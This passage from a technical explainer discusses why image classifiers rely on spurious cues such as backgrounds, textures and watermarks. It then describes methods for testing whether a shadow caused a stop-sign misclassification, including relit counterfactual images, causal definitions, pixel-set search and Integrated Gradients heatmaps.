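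Beery and colleagues trained a convolutional network on pictures from ten locations. It mislabelled 19.06% of new pictures from those locations and 41.04% of pictures from nine locations not used in training. The two test sets had a similar overall mix of species, so that probably doesn't explain the difference. When they trained and tested a classifier on pictures cropped tightly to the animals, the error rates fell to 8.14% and 19.56%.

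Cropping cut the gap from about 22 points to 11. This suggests that the scenery caused part of the gap, although cropping also makes the animal larger in the network's input. The network may have learned to associate certain bushes with certain species, or the new scenery may have interfered with recognition. New locations also differ in light, camera and viewing angle, which seem more like unfamiliar disturbances than learned associations. The experiment can't separate these causes because nobody swapped the backgrounds while keeping the animals the same.

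### Texture against shape

Texture is less clearly irrelevant than a copyright tag. Elephant skin helps identify an elephant, but a classifier that relies on skin alone will fail on a drawing. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues tested convolutional neural networks (CNNs) for this reliance on texture in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018), using 1,280 pictures in which a program had repainted one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin.

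Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time. ResNet-50, the network Mishra and colleagues later used for road signs, chose it only 22.1% of the time, and three other convolutional networks chose it between 17% and 43% of the time. Geirhos and colleagues then trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet pictures repainted in the styles of random paintings, so that texture no longer indicated the class. This network chose the shape 81% of the time. Since the network's design hadn't changed, the preference for texture was largely learned from the training images.

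For several years this was the standard account of how such networks classify images. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) dispute it in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*. They point out that the texture covers the whole background of the repainted pictures, which gives it more weight than the shape, and that it includes parts of the other object's outline and colour. The human subjects also answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have biased them towards shape.

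Burgert and colleagues removed one cue at a time and measured how much of its original accuracy each classifier kept, rather than testing images in which two cues conflict.

| What they removed | ResNet-50, basic training | ResNet-50, modern training | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texture, with a smoothing filter | 80% | | |
| Overall shape, by shuffling a 3-by-3 grid of patches | 83% | | |
| Local shape, by shuffling a 6-by-6 grid | 28% | 62% | 76% |

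The researchers conclude that the older network depended mainly on local shapes, such as parts of an object, and that better training reduces this dependence. ConvNeXtV2, a newer convolutional network, kept 65% of its accuracy without local shape.

Their comparison has a weakness too. By their measurements, a smoothing filter with nearly the same settings left about half of the texture, while the fine shuffling left less than a fifth of the shape. That may explain some of the difference between 80% and 28%. Shuffled pictures also look like nothing in the training set, so part of the loss could come from the disturbance itself. The safest conclusion seems to be that older networks relied heavily on small-scale detail of both kinds. If the sign classifier does the same, a shadow border that cuts through the letters of "STOP" damages some of the evidence it uses most.

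### Backgrounds

*Noise or Signal* by Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) most clearly separates the effect of a learned cue, here the background, from the effect of disturbing the image. They grouped part of ImageNet into nine broad classes, such as dogs, insects and vehicles, then cut out the objects and pasted them onto other backgrounds. Because cutting and pasting alone makes a picture look odd, they included a control in which the new background came from another picture of the same class. The results below are for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet.

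| Test pictures | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original photographs | 96.2% |
| Object on a background from its own class | 82.3% |
| Object on a background from a random class | 76.3% |

Accuracy fell by 14 points when the background still matched the class, mostly because the pictures looked unfamiliar. It fell by another 6 points when the background no longer matched, and a learned cue explains this second loss. Attributing the full 20-point drop to backgrounds would have made the network look more than three times as dependent on them as it was. The other ImageNet networks tested lost between 8 and 14 points from mismatched backgrounds.

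Networks that Xiao and colleagues trained on backgrounds alone named the right class 40% to 50% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. For 87.5% of the objects, the researchers found a background that made a network name the background's class instead of the object's. That is a worst case, like the shadows that a program picks to cause an error, and few backgrounds had this effect in ordinary use.

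Neuhaus and colleagues looked for more specific cues. They split each class's logit into contributions from different patterns of activation and had a person check the most suspicious patterns, which took about 45 seconds per class. They found 322 harmful cues in 233 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. For example, bird feeders triggered the label "hummingbird" and graffiti triggered "freight car". About 15% of the training pictures of hummingbirds showed a feeder, and another 15% showed part of one.

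To confirm that the networks used these cues, the team collected real photographs that contained the cue but not the object, so image editing could not have caused the errors. Four quite different networks all labeled pictures of empty feeders as hummingbirds. They even did so for pictures of bees on a feeder, although "bee" is one of the classes. Because such different networks made the same error, it most likely came from the training pictures. The method can't measure a drop in accuracy on hummingbirds, since the photographs contain none.

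### What newer models still do

Training on more data makes networks less dependent on irrelevant cues, up to a point. Neuhaus and colleagues measured how well a network's probability for a class separated pictures of that class from pictures containing only the cue. The score is again an AUC, and 1 would mean no dependence on the cue. ConvNeXt-L, a large convolutional network, scored 0.803 when trained only on the 1,000 classes and 0.910 when first trained on a bigger version of ImageNet with many more classes. Some of the cues, including bird feeders, are classes in the bigger version. The best models trained on still larger collections scored about 0.92. These scores probably overstate the dependence somewhat, because the team kept only pictures that had fooled at least two of four networks.

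*Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (Kang, 2025) found the same sort of dependence in transformers. Several models labeled many images in certain ImageNet classes largely by their watermarks or backgrounds. Two transformers with the same design could differ considerably in their reliance on these cues if they were trained differently.

The broadest recent measurement is from November 2026. Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, tested 35 models, including convolutional networks, vision transformers and models that combine images with text. They pasted objects onto 1,137 scenes from which they had removed the original object, and ranked the combinations by how much the object's class differed from the class the scene came from. To measure the difference, they used the weights that turn a network's last internal layer into logits. Each class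 i has its own list of weights uᵢ, and two classes that look alike tend to have lists that point in similar directions:

distance(i, j) = 1 − (uᵢ · uⱼ) / (‖uᵢ‖ ‖uⱼ‖)

They put this distance on a common scale and averaged it over ten networks. All 35 models became less accurate as the distance grew, losing about 9 to 19 points between the closest and most distant backgrounds. The objects were pasted in at every distance, so the odd look of pasted pictures can't explain the decline. CLIP, which learned from captioned pictures, also became less accurate.

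The models' accuracy was 12 to 16 percentage points lower for objects on plain backgrounds than for the original photographs. When the object was painted out, leaving only the scene, six representative models still identified it 13.3% of the time on average, compared with 0.1% for guessing among 1,000 classes. Some pictures may have kept traces of the object, but these are unlikely to explain so large a difference.

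The decline came mostly from natural scenes, and in some scenes with buildings or furniture, accuracy rose with distance. The decline also depends on measuring distance by appearance. When Bersch and colleagues ranked the classes by their place in WordNet, a dictionary that arranges words by meaning, the curve had a different shape. These figures can't be compared directly with the 6 to 14 points that Xiao and colleagues found, because nine broad classes are easier to tell apart than a thousand narrow ones. But they do show that backgrounds have continued to influence classifiers through several generations of models.

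### Why test sets miss these errors

Developers usually split one collection of pictures at random into a training set and a test set, so any accidental pattern in the collection appears in both. In their comparison of repair methods, *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations*, Delzer and Bender (2026) give this as the reason why average accuracy overestimates how well such models will work elsewhere.

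Relying on an irrelevant cue can lower a classifier's test score only slightly. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a network labels every shadowed road sign "speed limit" and makes no other mistakes. Its training data cont	includes many shadowed speed-limit signs but very few shadowed stop signs.

| | Shadowed stop signs | Shadowed speed-limit signs | Errors | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
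| Test set from the same collection | 5 of 1,000 | 200 of 1,000 | 5 | 99.75% |
| Roads where shadows fall evenly | 200 of 1,000 | 200 of 1,000 | 200 | 90% |

Using an irrelevant cue can even improve a network's test score. If a network that ignores shadows misreads ten of the 200 shadowed speed-limit signs because they are hard to see, it makes more errors on the test set than the network that relies on them. Anyone choosing between the two by accuracy would wrongly choose the network that relies on shadows.

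Ribeiro and colleagues trained two classifiers to tell Christian from atheist posts in an old set of online discussions, one on the raw text and one after removing giveaways such as the names of frequent writers. The classifier trained on raw text scored higher on the test set (94.0% against 88.6%) but lower on newly collected web pages about the same subjects (57.3% against 69.0%). In the horse case, the classifier that used the tag scored 80.45% on a standard measure of precision and the convolutional network scored 81.60%, so nobody could tell from the scores that one of them was relying on copyright notices.

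GTSRB keeps all images of one physical sign in the same set, but this only partly guards against irrelevant cues because the training and test signs come from the same recordings. If speed-limit signs were in the shade more often than other signs on those drives, the same was true in the test set.

A test set can also miss errors because it lacks the pictures that would reveal them. Every picture in ImageNet's test set shows a member of some class, so hardly any show an empty bird feeder, and a network that labels empty feeders as hummingbirds loses almost no accuracy. Testing on pictures from a new source can reveal more of these errors, but not all. DeGrave and colleagues found that patient position differed between positive and negative X-rays in both of their collections, so a network that uses position can do fairly well at an outside hospital without using any information from the lungs.

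### Which kind of error a shadow causes

Unlike a copyright tag, a shadow can fall on any sign. Neuhaus and colleagues describe a similar case in ImageNet. Jets of water appear in pictures of both fountains and fireboats, but more often with fireboats, so networks label many fountains "fireboat". If shadows appeared more often on speed-limit signs in the training data, a network could likewise label a shaded stop sign "speed limit".

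In the published experiments, shadows seem to act more like a disturbance than a learned cue. A learned cue should push shadowed signs towards one class or a few, but in the tests by Zhong and colleagues, the wrong label depended on where the shadow fell and which sign it covered. Their networks were trained on ordinary sign pictures, though, and a network trained on other pictures might have learned to treat shadow as a cue.

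The logits of the case image fit both explanations. A disturbance would explain the lower stop logit, while the higher speed-limit logit suggests a learned cue. But a network trained on GTSRB, which contains many speed-limit signs, may favour that label whenever the evidence is poor. Testing a yield sign under the same shadow would help distinguish the two explanations. If the network has learned to associate shadows with speed-limit signs, the shadow should also raise the yield sign's speed-limit logit, and by more than an equally damaging patch of blur does.

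## Testing whether the shadow caused the error

The investigator first has to reproduce the wrong answer and confirm that it came from the classifier. The most direct test is then to remove the shadow from the case image, leave everything else unchanged and run the network again. If the margin rises from −1 to above zero, the network would have labelled the sign correctly without the shadow.

### Reproducing the error

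The investigator needs the original camera frame, the coordinates of the crop, the preprocessing steps (such as resizing and brightness adjustment) and the exact version of the network's weights. A screenshot or a recompressed copy of the frame is a poor substitute because a margin of −1 is small, and even slight changes to the pixels could push it above zero and remove the error. In tests on single signs, Temel and colleagues found that decoding errors in compressed video lowered every classifier's accuracy by at least 30%, even at the mildest of five levels. Such errors do far more damage than saving a photograph again at lower quality, since they can move part of a sign to another place in the picture.

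Running the saved crop through the saved network should give logits of 3, 2 and 4 again. Differences many decimal places down are normal because processors round differently. Larger ones mean that the copy differs from the original system, for instance in its resizing method or the order of its colour channels. The network's file format can matter too. *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong* (Kelly, Chanchal and Blake, 2025) compared 15 image classifiers and converted them all to ONNX, a format common in deployed systems, to match real conditions as closely as possible.

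A wrong label on the dashboard can also come from other parts of the system. If a crop drawn by hand gives a positive margin, the detector put its box in the wrong place. If "stop" has the highest logit in the single frame, the error came from the vote across frames or, in some commercial cars, from the memory of an earlier sign. The dark band may be dirt on the lens rather than a shadow. Temel and colleagues found that such dirt can cut sign detection performance by half. Dirt stays in the same part of the frame as the car approaches, while a shadow on the sign moves with the sign.

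### Choosing the contrast

The question "Why speed limit?" is too vague to test because the answer depends on the alternative label. The shadow may explain why "speed limit" beat "stop" without explaining why it beat "yield". *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (Kelly and Chockler, 2025) quotes a standard definition of a contrastive explanation as a minimal set of features that, if altered, can change the decision. That definition accepts any new label, but the test for the case image should be stricter, since an edit that turned "speed limit" into "yield" would leave the sign misread. The question should therefore be "Why speed limit rather than stop?", with the margin between those two classes as the measure.

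The investigator should also write down both logits, because the margin alone doesn't show which of them the shadow changed.

### Making the unshadowed twin

Photographing the sign again after the shadow has moved gives a real picture, but the light and the camera settings may have changed too. *Physics-based Shadow Image Decomposition for Shadow Removal* (2020) describes this problem in a standard collection of paired photographs. In the 45-scene test set, the pictures without a shadow often differed in colour from the shadowed ones even where no shadow had fallen. A linear correction fitted to the lit areas reduced the average difference from 6.83 to 2.6.

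Editing the original photograph avoids this. The simplest edit reverses the shadow model that Zhong and colleagues used and divides the lightness inside the shadow by k. White paint with a lightness of 39 returns to about 90 if k is 0.43. The division also makes any noise in the shaded pixels more than twice as strong. *Shadow Removal via Shadow Image Decomposition* (2019) adds a treatment of soft edges, which can be written like this:

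relit = w · shadowed + b

twin = α · relit + (1 − α) · shadowed

The numbers w and b brighten a colour channel. The weight α is 1 in full shade, 0 in full light, and between 0 and 1 in the penumbra, the band where the shade fades out. That method estimates these values with neural networks, but an investigator could set them by hand for a single photograph.

A generative model can produce a more natural result and do more hidden damage. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *FreeShadow*, remove shadows with Stable Diffusion, which generates pictures by removing noise step by step. The model works on a compressed version with an eighth of the original width and height, so a sign of 32 by 32 pixels would shrink to a grid of 4 by 4 unless someone enlarged it first. Because this compression distorts fine texture, the researchers take only the local brightness from the generated picture and keep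 the texture of the original. They rescale each small patch so that its mean μ and standard deviation σ match the generated patch:

new patch = (original − μ(original)) / σ(original) · σ(generated) + μ(generated)

They rely more on generated detail at the shadow's border, because the abrupt change in light damages the original there. On a stop sign, that border may cross the letters. *Structure-Guided Diffusion Models for High-Fidelity Portrait Shadow Removal* (2025) reports that a standard Stable Diffusion model noticeably altered the structure of the pictures it was supposed to relight. If a generator redraws a half-shaded "O" more cleanly, the margin will rise mostly because the letter's shape changed, not because the lighting did.

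A successful removal relights the shaded area and leaves the lit area unchanged, according to *Interactive Removal and Ground Truth for Difficult Shadow Scenes* (2016). Subtracting the twin from the case image shows whether the lit area has changed. Putting the shadow back into the twin is a stronger check. If the margin returns to about −1, the shadow accounts for the difference. If it stays above zero, the removal also altered something else that affected the margin.

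Blur is harder to undo because it destroys detail. It is safer to start from a sharp frame of the same sign, perhaps from later in the approach, and add the shadow and the blur to it separately.

### When two causes are needed

Suppose the investigator now has four versions of the photograph, with these margins:

| | Blurred | Sharp |
|---|---|---|
| Shadowed | −1 (the case image) | +1 |
| Unshadowed | +3 | +5 |

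Only the case image, which has both the shadow and the blur, has a negative margin. Removing either one restores the right label. Adding the shadow alone to the sharp sign lowers the margin to +1, and adding the blur alone lowers it to +3, so the label stays correct in both cases. The shadow therefore caused the error, but only together with the blur.

A cause is necessary if, other things being equal, the error would not have occurred without it. The shadow and the blur are both necessary here. A cause is sufficient if it produces the error in an otherwise clear picture. Neither the shadow nor the blur is sufficient alone, but they are sufficient together, which makes them joint causes.

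In this example the two effects add. The shadow lowers the margin by four points and the blur lowers it by two, whether or not the other is present. The clear sign has a margin of five points, so the network still reads it correctly with either the shadow or the blur, but misreads it with both.

Real measurements may be less simple. If the sharp, shadowed sign had a margin of +3 instead of +1, the shadow would lower the margin by two points in a sharp picture and four in a blurred one, so no single number would describe how much it contributed to the error.

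Removing one thing at a time can also miss a cause completely. Suppose the clear sign still has a margin of +5, but the shadow and the blur each lower it by six points. Either one alone brings the margin to −1, and both together bring it to −7. Removing only the shadow then raises the margin to −1, which leaves the label wrong, and an investigator who stopped there would wrongly rule out the shadow as a cause.

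Kelly and Chockler use a definition of "actual cause", from the computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl, that covers both situations. It has three conditions. First, the cause and the outcome must both have occurred. Second, changing the cause, possibly while holding some other factors at their actual values, must remove the outcome. Third, changing only part of the cause must not be enough to remove the outcome in this way. In the original example, the shadow and the blur each meet these conditions separately. In the version where each subtracts six points, they meet the conditions only together, so the shadow is one part of the cause.

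### Varying the shadow

Removing a shadow takes away its darkness, border and position together. To find out which of these matters, the investigator changes one and keeps the others fixed.

The test of depth raises k in steps from its original value to 1. Suppose the shadow has a k of 0.43 and its effect on the margin is proportional to the lightness it removes. In the blurred picture, the margin would then reach zero when the shadow is at three quarters of its original depth, at a k of about 0.57. A sudden drop in the margin at some depth would instead suggest that the shadow had made one detail, such as a letter, too faint to detect.

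To test position, the investigator moves the same shadow across the sign in steps, and also onto the background next to it. These steps should be chosen in advance, because a program that searches for a harmful position will find one on most signs, as Zhong and colleagues showed. To test edge sharpness, the investigator widens the penumbra but keeps the middle of the shadow equally dark. Darkening the whole sign evenly is also useful, because it keeps the darkness but removes the shadow's border from the sign's face.

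The next step is to add the same shadow and blur to other stop signs, and to signs of other classes. If the shadow lowers the margin of most stop signs by about four points, the case image is an example of a general weakness. If it hardly affects them, something about this sign or this exact position is responsible.

Retraining the network several times on the same images, with different random starting weights, shows how much of the error was due to chance. If nearly every copy misreads the case image, the cause probably lies in the training images or the design of the network. A few correct readings would not disprove this, because the investigator chose the image after one network misread it, and the margin was only −1. Some copies would probably have a positive margin and read the sign correctly.

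### Three explanations of a shadow error

Even if these tests prove that the shadow was necessary for the error, they won't explain why the network responds to shadows as it does. Shade may be a spurious cue for speed-limit signs, or the training data may have included too few shaded stop signs. Or the shadow's edges may activate features unrelated to shadows, a kind of interference that comes from how networks store features. The expected results below are based on reasoning rather than findings.

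| Test | Shade went with speed-limit signs | Shaded stop signs were rare | Edges activate unrelated features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same shadow on a yield sign | Speed-limit logit rises | Little harm if shaded yield signs were common | Result depends on where the edge falls |
| Softer edge, equally dark | Little change | Little change | Margin recovers |
| Shadow moved a short way | Little change | Change depends on how much lettering it covers | Large, irregular changes |
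| Retrained copies | Same wrong label in most | Low stop logit in most, wrong label may vary | Different shadows cause errors in different copies |

The edge test is probably the most informative about interference, but it is not conclusive. A soft shadow edge also damages the outlines of the letters less, so the margin could recover somewhat under any of these explanations. Comparing a shadow edge that crosses the letters with one that crosses only plain red paint would help separate the two effects.

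The explanations are compatible, so more than one of the expected patterns may appear in the same network. For example, if the training set had few shaded stop signs, training would rarely have weakened the connection between shadow edges and the speed-limit logit.

### Finding the pixels that matter

Unlike the tests so far, which target the shadow, other methods search the whole image without assuming that the shadow caused the error. The simplest is occlusion, which moves a grey square across the picture and records the margin at each position. If covering a spot on the shadow's border makes the margin positive, that spot probably contributed to the error.

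Kelly and Chockler give exact definitions of three kinds of pixel set. A set is sufficient if the network still gives the original label when all other pixels are masked. It is necessary if masking only that set changes the label. It is complete if it is both sufficient and necessary. Each kind of set must also be minimal, so no smaller part of it meets the same definition.

Finding such sets exactly is infeasible. A 32-by-32-pixel image has 2^1024 possible subsets of pixels, a number with 309 digits, and Kelly and Chockler prove that the problem belongs to a class with no known efficient general method. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) solves easier, relaxed versions of the problem instead.

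Kelly and Chockler's program, ReX, finds approximate sets using only the network's outputs. It divides the image into four parts, masks them in every combination and checks which combinations keep the label. Parts that often appear in successful combinations get a higher score, and the program divides these into smaller parts and repeats the test. It repeats the whole process 20 times from different random divisions, then ranks the pixels by score. Finally, it copies pixels onto a blank image in order of rank until the original label appears. As it does so, it masks the same pixels in the original image until that image's label changes. The program took about 6 seconds per image for two convolutional networks and 16 seconds for a transformer.

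Here, a set of pixels is "sufficient" if it makes the label come first, whatever the network's confidence. The sufficient sets covered about 4% of the image on average, but recreating the network's original confidence took about 53% of the image. In one case, a few pixels of a washbasin were sufficient for the right label, but with a confidence of 4%, compared with 60% for the whole picture.

A sufficient set may also stop producing the same label when more of the image is visible. ResNet-50 labelled a small part of a ladybug photograph "ladybug", but switched to "eft" (a young newt) when Kelly and Chockler added at most 20 more pixels. It labelled the whole picture "ladybug" again. So if a set of pixels on the shadow's border is sufficient for "speed limit" on a blank background, that is weak evidence of their effect in the full photograph.

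Kelly, Chanchal and Blake also used ReX on misclassified images. Across their 15 networks, sufficient sets were larger when the label was wrong, but only by about 2.6 percentage points of the image's area, which is too little to identify an error in a single picture. The location of a set can be more informative than its size. Several networks labelled a grey fox "hyena", and their sufficient sets lay on the middle and rear of the body, leaving out the black-striped tail that helps people recognise the species.

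Different networks also used different pixels in the same picture. Kelly and colleagues measured the overlap between two sets A and B with the Dice coefficient, which is 1 for identical sets and 0 for sets with no pixel in common:

Dice(A, B) = 2 · |A ∩ B| / (|A| + |B|)

In a comparison of the best network from each of five designs, the average overlap between pixel sets was between 0.14 and 0.30, even on pictures that all five labelled correctly. A pixel set from one sign classifier should therefore not be used in place of another's.

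Small sets of pixels are often meaningless to people. *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* (2020) reduced small photographs to 5% of their pixels, and convolutional networks still classified them with very high accuracy. People classified 19.2% of them correctly, compared with roughly 94% of the full pictures. If the set for the case image is a scatter of dots, the method may have worked and still given the investigator nothing to interpret.

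*EXP-CAM* (Suhail, Anand and Sethi, 2025) gets more readable results by training a small network for each image to draw a compact mask. The training penalises large masks and isolated dots, and requires the label to stay the same when random noise replaces everything outside the mask. In one picture of a dog, the mask included the leash, which suggests that the classifier had learned to treat leashes as evidence of a dog. But the researchers set the penalty strengths by hand, and the size penalty varied from 5.3 to 80 between their examples. Someone who expects to find the shadow could adjust these settings until the mask covers it.

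### When the mask changes the answer

A sign with a grey or black patch on it is itself an unfamiliar image, and this can change the network's label. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) describes a vision transformer that correctly found a tumour in a brain scan, but changed its label to "healthy" when parts of the scan away from the tumour were masked, although the tumour was still visible. Someone who took the test at face value would conclude that the masked areas contained the evidence for a tumour.

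This distortion is called missingness bias, and it tends to push predictions towards particular classes. To measure it, Sridhar and colleagues compare how often the network chooses each class c on masked images and on whole ones:

bias = Σ p(c, masked) · ln( p(c, masked) / p(c, whole) )

The bias is zero if masking doesn't change the class frequencies. Suppose a network labels half of a set of whole images "stop" and half "speed limit", but after masking it labels 20% "stop" and 80% "speed limit". The bias is then 0.2 · ln(0.4) + 0.8 · ln(1.6), or about 0.19.

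A bias of this kind would be especially misleading for the case image, because covering almost any part of the sign would favour "speed limit" and make the shadow appear to matter less than it does. An easy first check is to see which label the network gives a blank image. If that label is "speed limit", an empty set of pixels is already sufficient under Kelly and Chockler's definition, and the search provides no information about the shadow.

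It is still unclear how serious the problem is. Kelly, Chanchal and Blake accept that virtually every image ReX creates is unlike the training data, but they take it as a good sign that networks still classify these images sensibly. They also cite earlier work in which the pixel sets nearly always overlapped the object. This evidence is reassuring for clear pictures, but less so for a sign with a margin of −1, where a small effect from the mask can decide the label.

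Filling the masked area with an average colour or generated scenery makes the image look more natural, but Sridhar and colleagues found that average values gave inconsistent results. Retraining the network on masked images often helps, but it produces a different network from the one that made the error. Their own remedy, MCal, leaves the network alone and corrects its logits z with a linear formula:

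corrected logits = W · z + b

MCal fits a matrix W and a vector b so that masked images get the same labels as whole ones, with a separate correction for each share of the image covered. For 43 sign classes, each correction would have 1,892 numbers. MCal often reduced the bias more than retraining did. But all the tests used medical data, and the image tests used a vision transformer, so its value for a convolutional sign classifier is unknown. MCal also corrects for the average effect of masking, which may differ from the effect of a particular patch on a particular sign.

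The unshadowed version of the image largely avoids missingness bias, because a fully lit stop sign resembles the images the network was trained on. This is a good reason to give the relighting test more weight than occlusion.

### Generated counterfactual images

Another family of methods lets a program choose the edit. It looks for a counterfactual image that is close to the original but gets the label "stop". Delaney, Pakrashi and colleagues (2022), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images*, describe the most influential version, which minimises this sum:

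(p(stop) − target)² + λ · (total change in pixel values)

The first part pushes the probability of "stop" towards a chosen target, and the second keeps the edit small. The number λ sets the balance between them.

The smallest edit that changes the label is often useless as an explanation. Tiny changes spread over many pixels can invisibly alter a label, and they show little beyond how near the image was to the boundary between two classes. *Looking in the Mirror* (Chowdhury, Phan and colleagues, 2025) checks for this by blurring each edited image and testing whether the new label remains. On handwritten digits, blurring lowered the success rates of two earlier methods from 100% to 79% and 61%.

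Their own method, Mirror-CFE, kept 99%, but passing the check doesn't prove that an edit is meaningful. Mirror-CFE scored equally well on pictures of clothes, where the researchers judged that most of its smallest successful edits still looked like imperceptible changes that fool the network. The check has another flaw for the case image, because blur is one of the suspected causes and would lower the margin by itself.

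Mirror-CFE does suit a question about two classes. In the network's last internal layer, the boundary between "stop" and "speed limit" is a flat surface, and the method moves the image's internal representation straight across it. If t is the fraction of the way to the mirror image on the other side, the margin changes as follows:

margin(t) = (1 − 2t) · margin(0)

The case image starts at −1, reaches 0 halfway and ends at +1. A second network is trained to turn each point along the path into a picture, so the investigator can see what changes first. Only a test on signs could show whether the shadow would fade in such a sequence.

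People edit misread images differently from programs. When Delaney and colleagues asked people to correct handwritten digits and simple drawings that a network had misclassified, they made larger, meaningful changes that brought the picture closer to a typical member of the right class. Removing a shadow is this kind of edit. It may change half the pixels of the sign, so a program that tries to change as few pixels as possible would rarely choose it, even though it is the edit that tests whether the shadow caused the error.

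Diffusion models can make larger edits look realistic. *FiRe* (2026) describes how an early method, DiME, adds noise to a picture and then steers the removal of that noise towards the desired class. This is slow because the classifier needs a clean picture at every step, so the model has to finish removing the noise each time.

Realistic edits can again change too much. Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026) show in *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* that an edit meant to change a person's hair colour can also change gender and makeup, because these traits occurred together in the training pictures. *Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering* (2025) describes a program that added dark patches to women's chins when it made their faces older, apparently because older men in the data often had beards. If most shaded signs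 in a generator's training pictures were in poor condition, it might likewise clean the paint while removing the shadow.

*MaskDiME* (2026) edits only selected regions, which protects the rest of the sign, but it may still redraw the letters inside those regions. Bender and colleagues instead split the image's representation into separate components and change one at a time. In a classifier of railway cars, they identified two cues for "freight car": graffiti, which Neuhaus and colleagues had already found, and a view down a receding track, which was new. If one component corresponded to shade, the same approach could test shade separately from wear or dirt.

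*Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues, 2026) avoids using a generator, because a generator's tendencies are hard to separate from the classifier's. For a scan labelled "no tumour", the program finds the most similar scan labelled "tumour" and looks up the pixels that were sufficient for that label. It then shifts a small patch of the first scan towards those pixel values, step by step, until the label changes. The tests included tumours that the network had missed.

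On brain scans, this worked for 85% of images while keeping each one within a fairly small visual distance of the original. A rival method based on a generative network changed the label of most scans, but its results were all further from the originals, measured pixel by pixel, than 99% of pairs of scans in the dataset were from each other.

For the misread sign, the same program would copy pixel values from stop signs that the network reads correctly. It might change the label to "stop" by brightening a patch of one letter while leaving the shadow in place. This would show one change that is enough to correct the label, but with a margin of only −1, many unrelated changes would also be enough.

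## Heatmaps and verbal explanations of a single prediction

A heatmap scores each pixel or region of an image for its contribution to one prediction and displays the scores as colours. Investigators often start with a heatmap because it requires neither an edited photograph nor a suspected cause. Experiments between 2018 and 2026 suggest that a bright line along the shadow's border in a heatmap of the case image would be weak evidence that the border caused the error, because many methods highlight strong edges and bright areas whether or not the network relies on them.

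### Gradients

The simplest heatmap uses the same calculation as training. Backpropagation can find how an output F would change with each pixel xᵢ, just as it finds how the loss would change with each weight:

score(i) = ∂F / ∂xᵢ

F may be the logit of one class or the margin between two classes. A large positive score means that brightening the pixel slightly would raise F.

However, a shadow is a large change, and the gradient only describes the effect of small ones. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) illustrates the problem with a network that has a single input, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x). Its output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so the input gets no credit, even though the output would be 0 if x were 0. The same happens in a photograph when a shadow is so dark that lightening it slightly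 doesn't change the margin.

Gradient maps also tend to look noisy. One remedy is SmoothGrad, which Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, write as the average of the maps E for N copies of the image, each with different random noise g added:

smoothed map = (1/N) · Σ E(x + gₙ)

Averaging explanations over noisy copies of the case image could mislead. The image's margin is only −1, so the noise may change the network's answer to "stop" for some copies, and the average would then mix explanations of two different answers. Another method, guided backpropagation, produces sharper pictures by setting negative gradients to zero at every ReLU during the backward pass.

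### Integrated Gradients on the case image

Sundararajan and colleagues proposed Integrated Gradients, which compares the image x with a baseline image x′. The method moves from the baseline to the image in small steps, averages each pixel's gradient along the way, and multiplies that average by the pixel's total change:

score(i) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ dα

α is 0 at the baseline and 1 at the image. The scores add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness. In practice, programs approximate the integral with a sum over 20 to 300 steps, which usually brings the total within 5% of this difference.

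The usual baseline is a black image, which stands for the absence of any object. *Robust Attribution Regularization* (2019) presents the formula more generally, as a way to divide up the change in output between any two inputs. For the misread sign, the unshadowed twin is a better baseline. It is as blurred as the case image, and the images along the path from one to the other show the same sign under darker and darker shadows. The twin has a margin of +3 and the case image has a margin of −1, so the scores must add up to −1 − 3 = −4.

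Suppose the shadow lowers the lightness of some white letters from 90 to 39 and of the red paint around them from 40 to 17. Suppose also that the margin depends only on the contrast between the two, which falls from 50 to 22. The margin drops steadily from +3 to −1 as the contrast falls to 29, three quarters of the way along the path, and then stays at −1. Each point of contrast lost lowers the margin by 4/21 over the first three quarters and has no effect over the last quarter. The average effect per point over the whole path is 3/4 · 4/21 = 1/7.

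| Part of the image | Change in lightness | Average gradient of the margin | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shaded letters | −51 | +1/7 | −7.3 |
| Shaded red paint | −23 | −1/7 | +3.3 |
| Everything outside the shadow | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | | −4.0 |

The plain gradient at the case image would be zero at every pixel in this example, because the margin has stopped changing by the time the shadow reaches its full depth.

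The paint gets a positive score because darker paint alone would make the letters stand out more. The shadow as a whole still lowers the stop sign's score by four points. Many heatmaps show only how large the scores are, not whether they are positive or negative, so the letters and the paint would both look bright even though they have opposite effects.

The lit part of the image would also score zero in a less simple example, because xᵢ − x′ᵢ is zero for any pixel that is the same in both pictures. If the network responded to the border between lit and shaded paint, the shaded side would get all of the score, even though an edge needs both sides. Because the twin differs from the case image only in the shadow, this heatmap can't show whether the blur or the background also lowered the margin.

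With a black baseline, the scores instead add up to the margin of the case image minus the margin of a black picture. The factor xᵢ − x′ᵢ becomes the pixel's own brightness, so a shaded pixel gets a smaller score than a lit one with the same average gradient. This tends to understate the contribution of the shaded area, which matters most in an investigation of a shadow.

The heatmap also depends on which output is explained. Suppose the twin has logits of 6 for "stop" and 3 for "speed limit", compared with 3 and 4 for the case image. The scores for the stop logit then add up to −3 and those for the speed-limit logit to +1. People often explain only the logit of the predicted label, here "speed limit", which would account for a quarter of the change in the margin. Integrated Gradients is linear, so subtracting the speed-limit map from the stop map gives the map for the margin, which totals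 −4.

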